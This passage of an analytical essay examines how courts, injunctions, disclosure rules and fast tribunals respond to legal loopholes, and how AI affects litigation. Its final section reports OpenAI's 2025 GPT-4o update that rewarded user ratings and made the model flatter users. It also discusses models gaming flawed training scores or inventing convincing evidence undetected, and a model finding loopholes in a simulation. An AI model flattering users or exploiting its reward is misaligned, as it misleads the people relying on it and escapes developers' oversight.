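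Governments have to act to get most of these advantages, while private actors get cheaper legal advice without any reform. Licensing and monitoring seem practical for an activity confined to a few large facilities, but hardly for the whole tax code. Better drafting alone is also unlikely to be enough, since new exploits kept appearing in SocioHack throughout 100 rounds of patching.

### Evidence and forecasts

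The clearest evidence so far concerns the number of lawsuits. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer accounted for about 11 percent of cases for two decades, but their share rose to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. Cases brought without a lawyer averaged about 23,000 a year between 2005 and 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a similar rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent, in about 2.8 million filings. That study and Shah and Levy's cover many of the same cases, so they don't independently confirm each other.

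Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a case, through a detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before generative AI spread, 1 percent of those from 2023, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The last figure comes from about 200 complaints, so the true share could plausibly be from 13 to 23 percent.

The evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the rise in filings without a lawyer, because everyone gained access to the new models at the same time, so there is no comparison group. But the pattern across types of case supports that explanation. These filings grew in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to write a well-organised account of what happened, but hardly grew in patent or securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise.

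Courts have more work as a result. Cases without a lawyer aren't ending any faster, and by mid-2025 they had 158 percent more docket entries (filings, orders and hearings) in their first 180 days than before AI. Some growth in court business has other causes. Legal Futures reports that Britain's Ministry of Justice attributed the latest increase in county court claims mainly to disputes over parking on private land.

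None of these figures shows people using AI to avoid the law. Most of the new litigants are plaintiffs, and the growth is weakest in the complicated fields where loopholes are most valuable. SocioHack shows that a model can find loopholes in a simulation. The claim that AI will produce loopholes in practice faster than courts can rule against them is still a forecast.

In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) expects AI to speed up changes in precedent by making litigation cheaper, which reduces what two sides save by settling. In Priest and Klein's model, if AI cut each side's trial costs from 10 to 4 on a claim worth 100, the sides would go to trial once their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differed by 8 percentage points, rather than 20. More trials would give courts more chances to revise their rules, so a loophole might not last as long. But AI might also help people write more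 complete contracts and so have fewer disputes. Thompson therefore expects the law to change faster mainly in fields such as accidents, where the parties usually have no contract. Overloaded courts might also raise fees or make it harder to sue, which would slow the process.

### What faster rulings give up

A court can order someone to stop before it has decided the case. An American plaintiff who wants such an interim injunction generally has to show that she is likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money can't repair later. The second condition makes injunctions hard to get when the only harm is financial, as in most of the examples above.

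The judge also has to decide on incomplete evidence. In 1986 Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, expressed the choice as a formula. If P is the plaintiff's chance of winning, Hₚ the harm to her if the court wrongly refuses the injunction and H_d the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it, the court should grant it when

P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d.

Suppose the plaintiff has a 60 percent chance of winning and would suffer a harm of 50 without a preliminary injunction, while the defendant would suffer a harm of 100 with one. The expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction is 30 (60 percent of 50), and the expected harm from wrongly granting it is 40 (40 percent of 100). The court should therefore refuse, and conduct that is probably unlawful continues until the final ruling.

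An injunction normally binds only the defendant and people acting with him, so it doesn't stop others who have copied the scheme. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over an executive order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court also limited whom an injunction can protect, holding that federal courts have no general power to issue one broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. This limit matters most when the government acts on a doubtful reading of the law, because it can keep applying the policy to people who haven't sued. The limit can also help a government close a loophole, since an injunction won by one company against a new regulation need not stop the government from enforcing it against all the others.

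Sohoni (2026), in *In CASA You Missed It*, stresses that *Trump v. CASA* left other routes to broad relief, including class actions, suits by states and statutes that let courts set aside an agency's action for everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* counted 34 nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration before the ruling. According to Legis1 (2026), 41.2 percent of them were still in effect a year later. But Bloomberg Law's *Post-CASA, Class Injunctions Face Heavy Burdens* (2026) reports that an appeals court decision in January appeared to make class actions even harder to use.

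Authorities detect questionable arrangements sooner when the law requires people to disclose them. Britain has required promoters to report certain kinds of tax scheme since 2004, and since 2014 its tax authority has been able to make people who use reported schemes pay the disputed tax before a tribunal rules. This stops users from profiting by delaying the case, but it also takes money from some people who will eventually win. Disclosure doesn't guarantee quick action. A 2003 American statute requires drug companies to file patent settlements like the one in *Actavis* with the Federal Trade Commission, but the Commission did not sue over that settlement until January 2009, more than two years after the companies settled.

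Specialised tribunals can decide much faster if the law accepts more mistakes. In British construction disputes, an adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide, and the loser must comply at once even if he plans to take the dispute to court. In *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* (2000), an adjudicator plainly miscalculated what one company owed another. The Court of Appeal held that his decision was still binding but suspended the payment because the recipient was insolvent.

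AI could shorten the wait further by summarising filings or drafting decisions. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing the result. Such a system may be sensitive to wording, as Choi found language models to be. Faster rulings also help planners learn. A tribunal that ruled within a month would reduce the number of the company's versions awaiting a decision from 24 to one, but it would also give the company about 24 rulings to study over two years.

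### Fast scores and slow discoveries

A company can profit from a practice while it waits for a court to rule, but a model in training usually receives its score before the next update. Developers may take longer to discover that the scoring was wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Its automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

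OpenAI reacted far faster than a court could have, but the flattery was easy for users to notice. A model that invents convincing evidence could go undetected for much longer. Far more than 24 attempts also pass in a training run before anyone looks. A developer who inspects a run every 20 steps, with 256 answers in each, lets 5,120 answers affect the model between inspections. If she discovers the flaw only after releasing the model, she can restore an earlier version, but some users will already have acted on the flawed model's advice.
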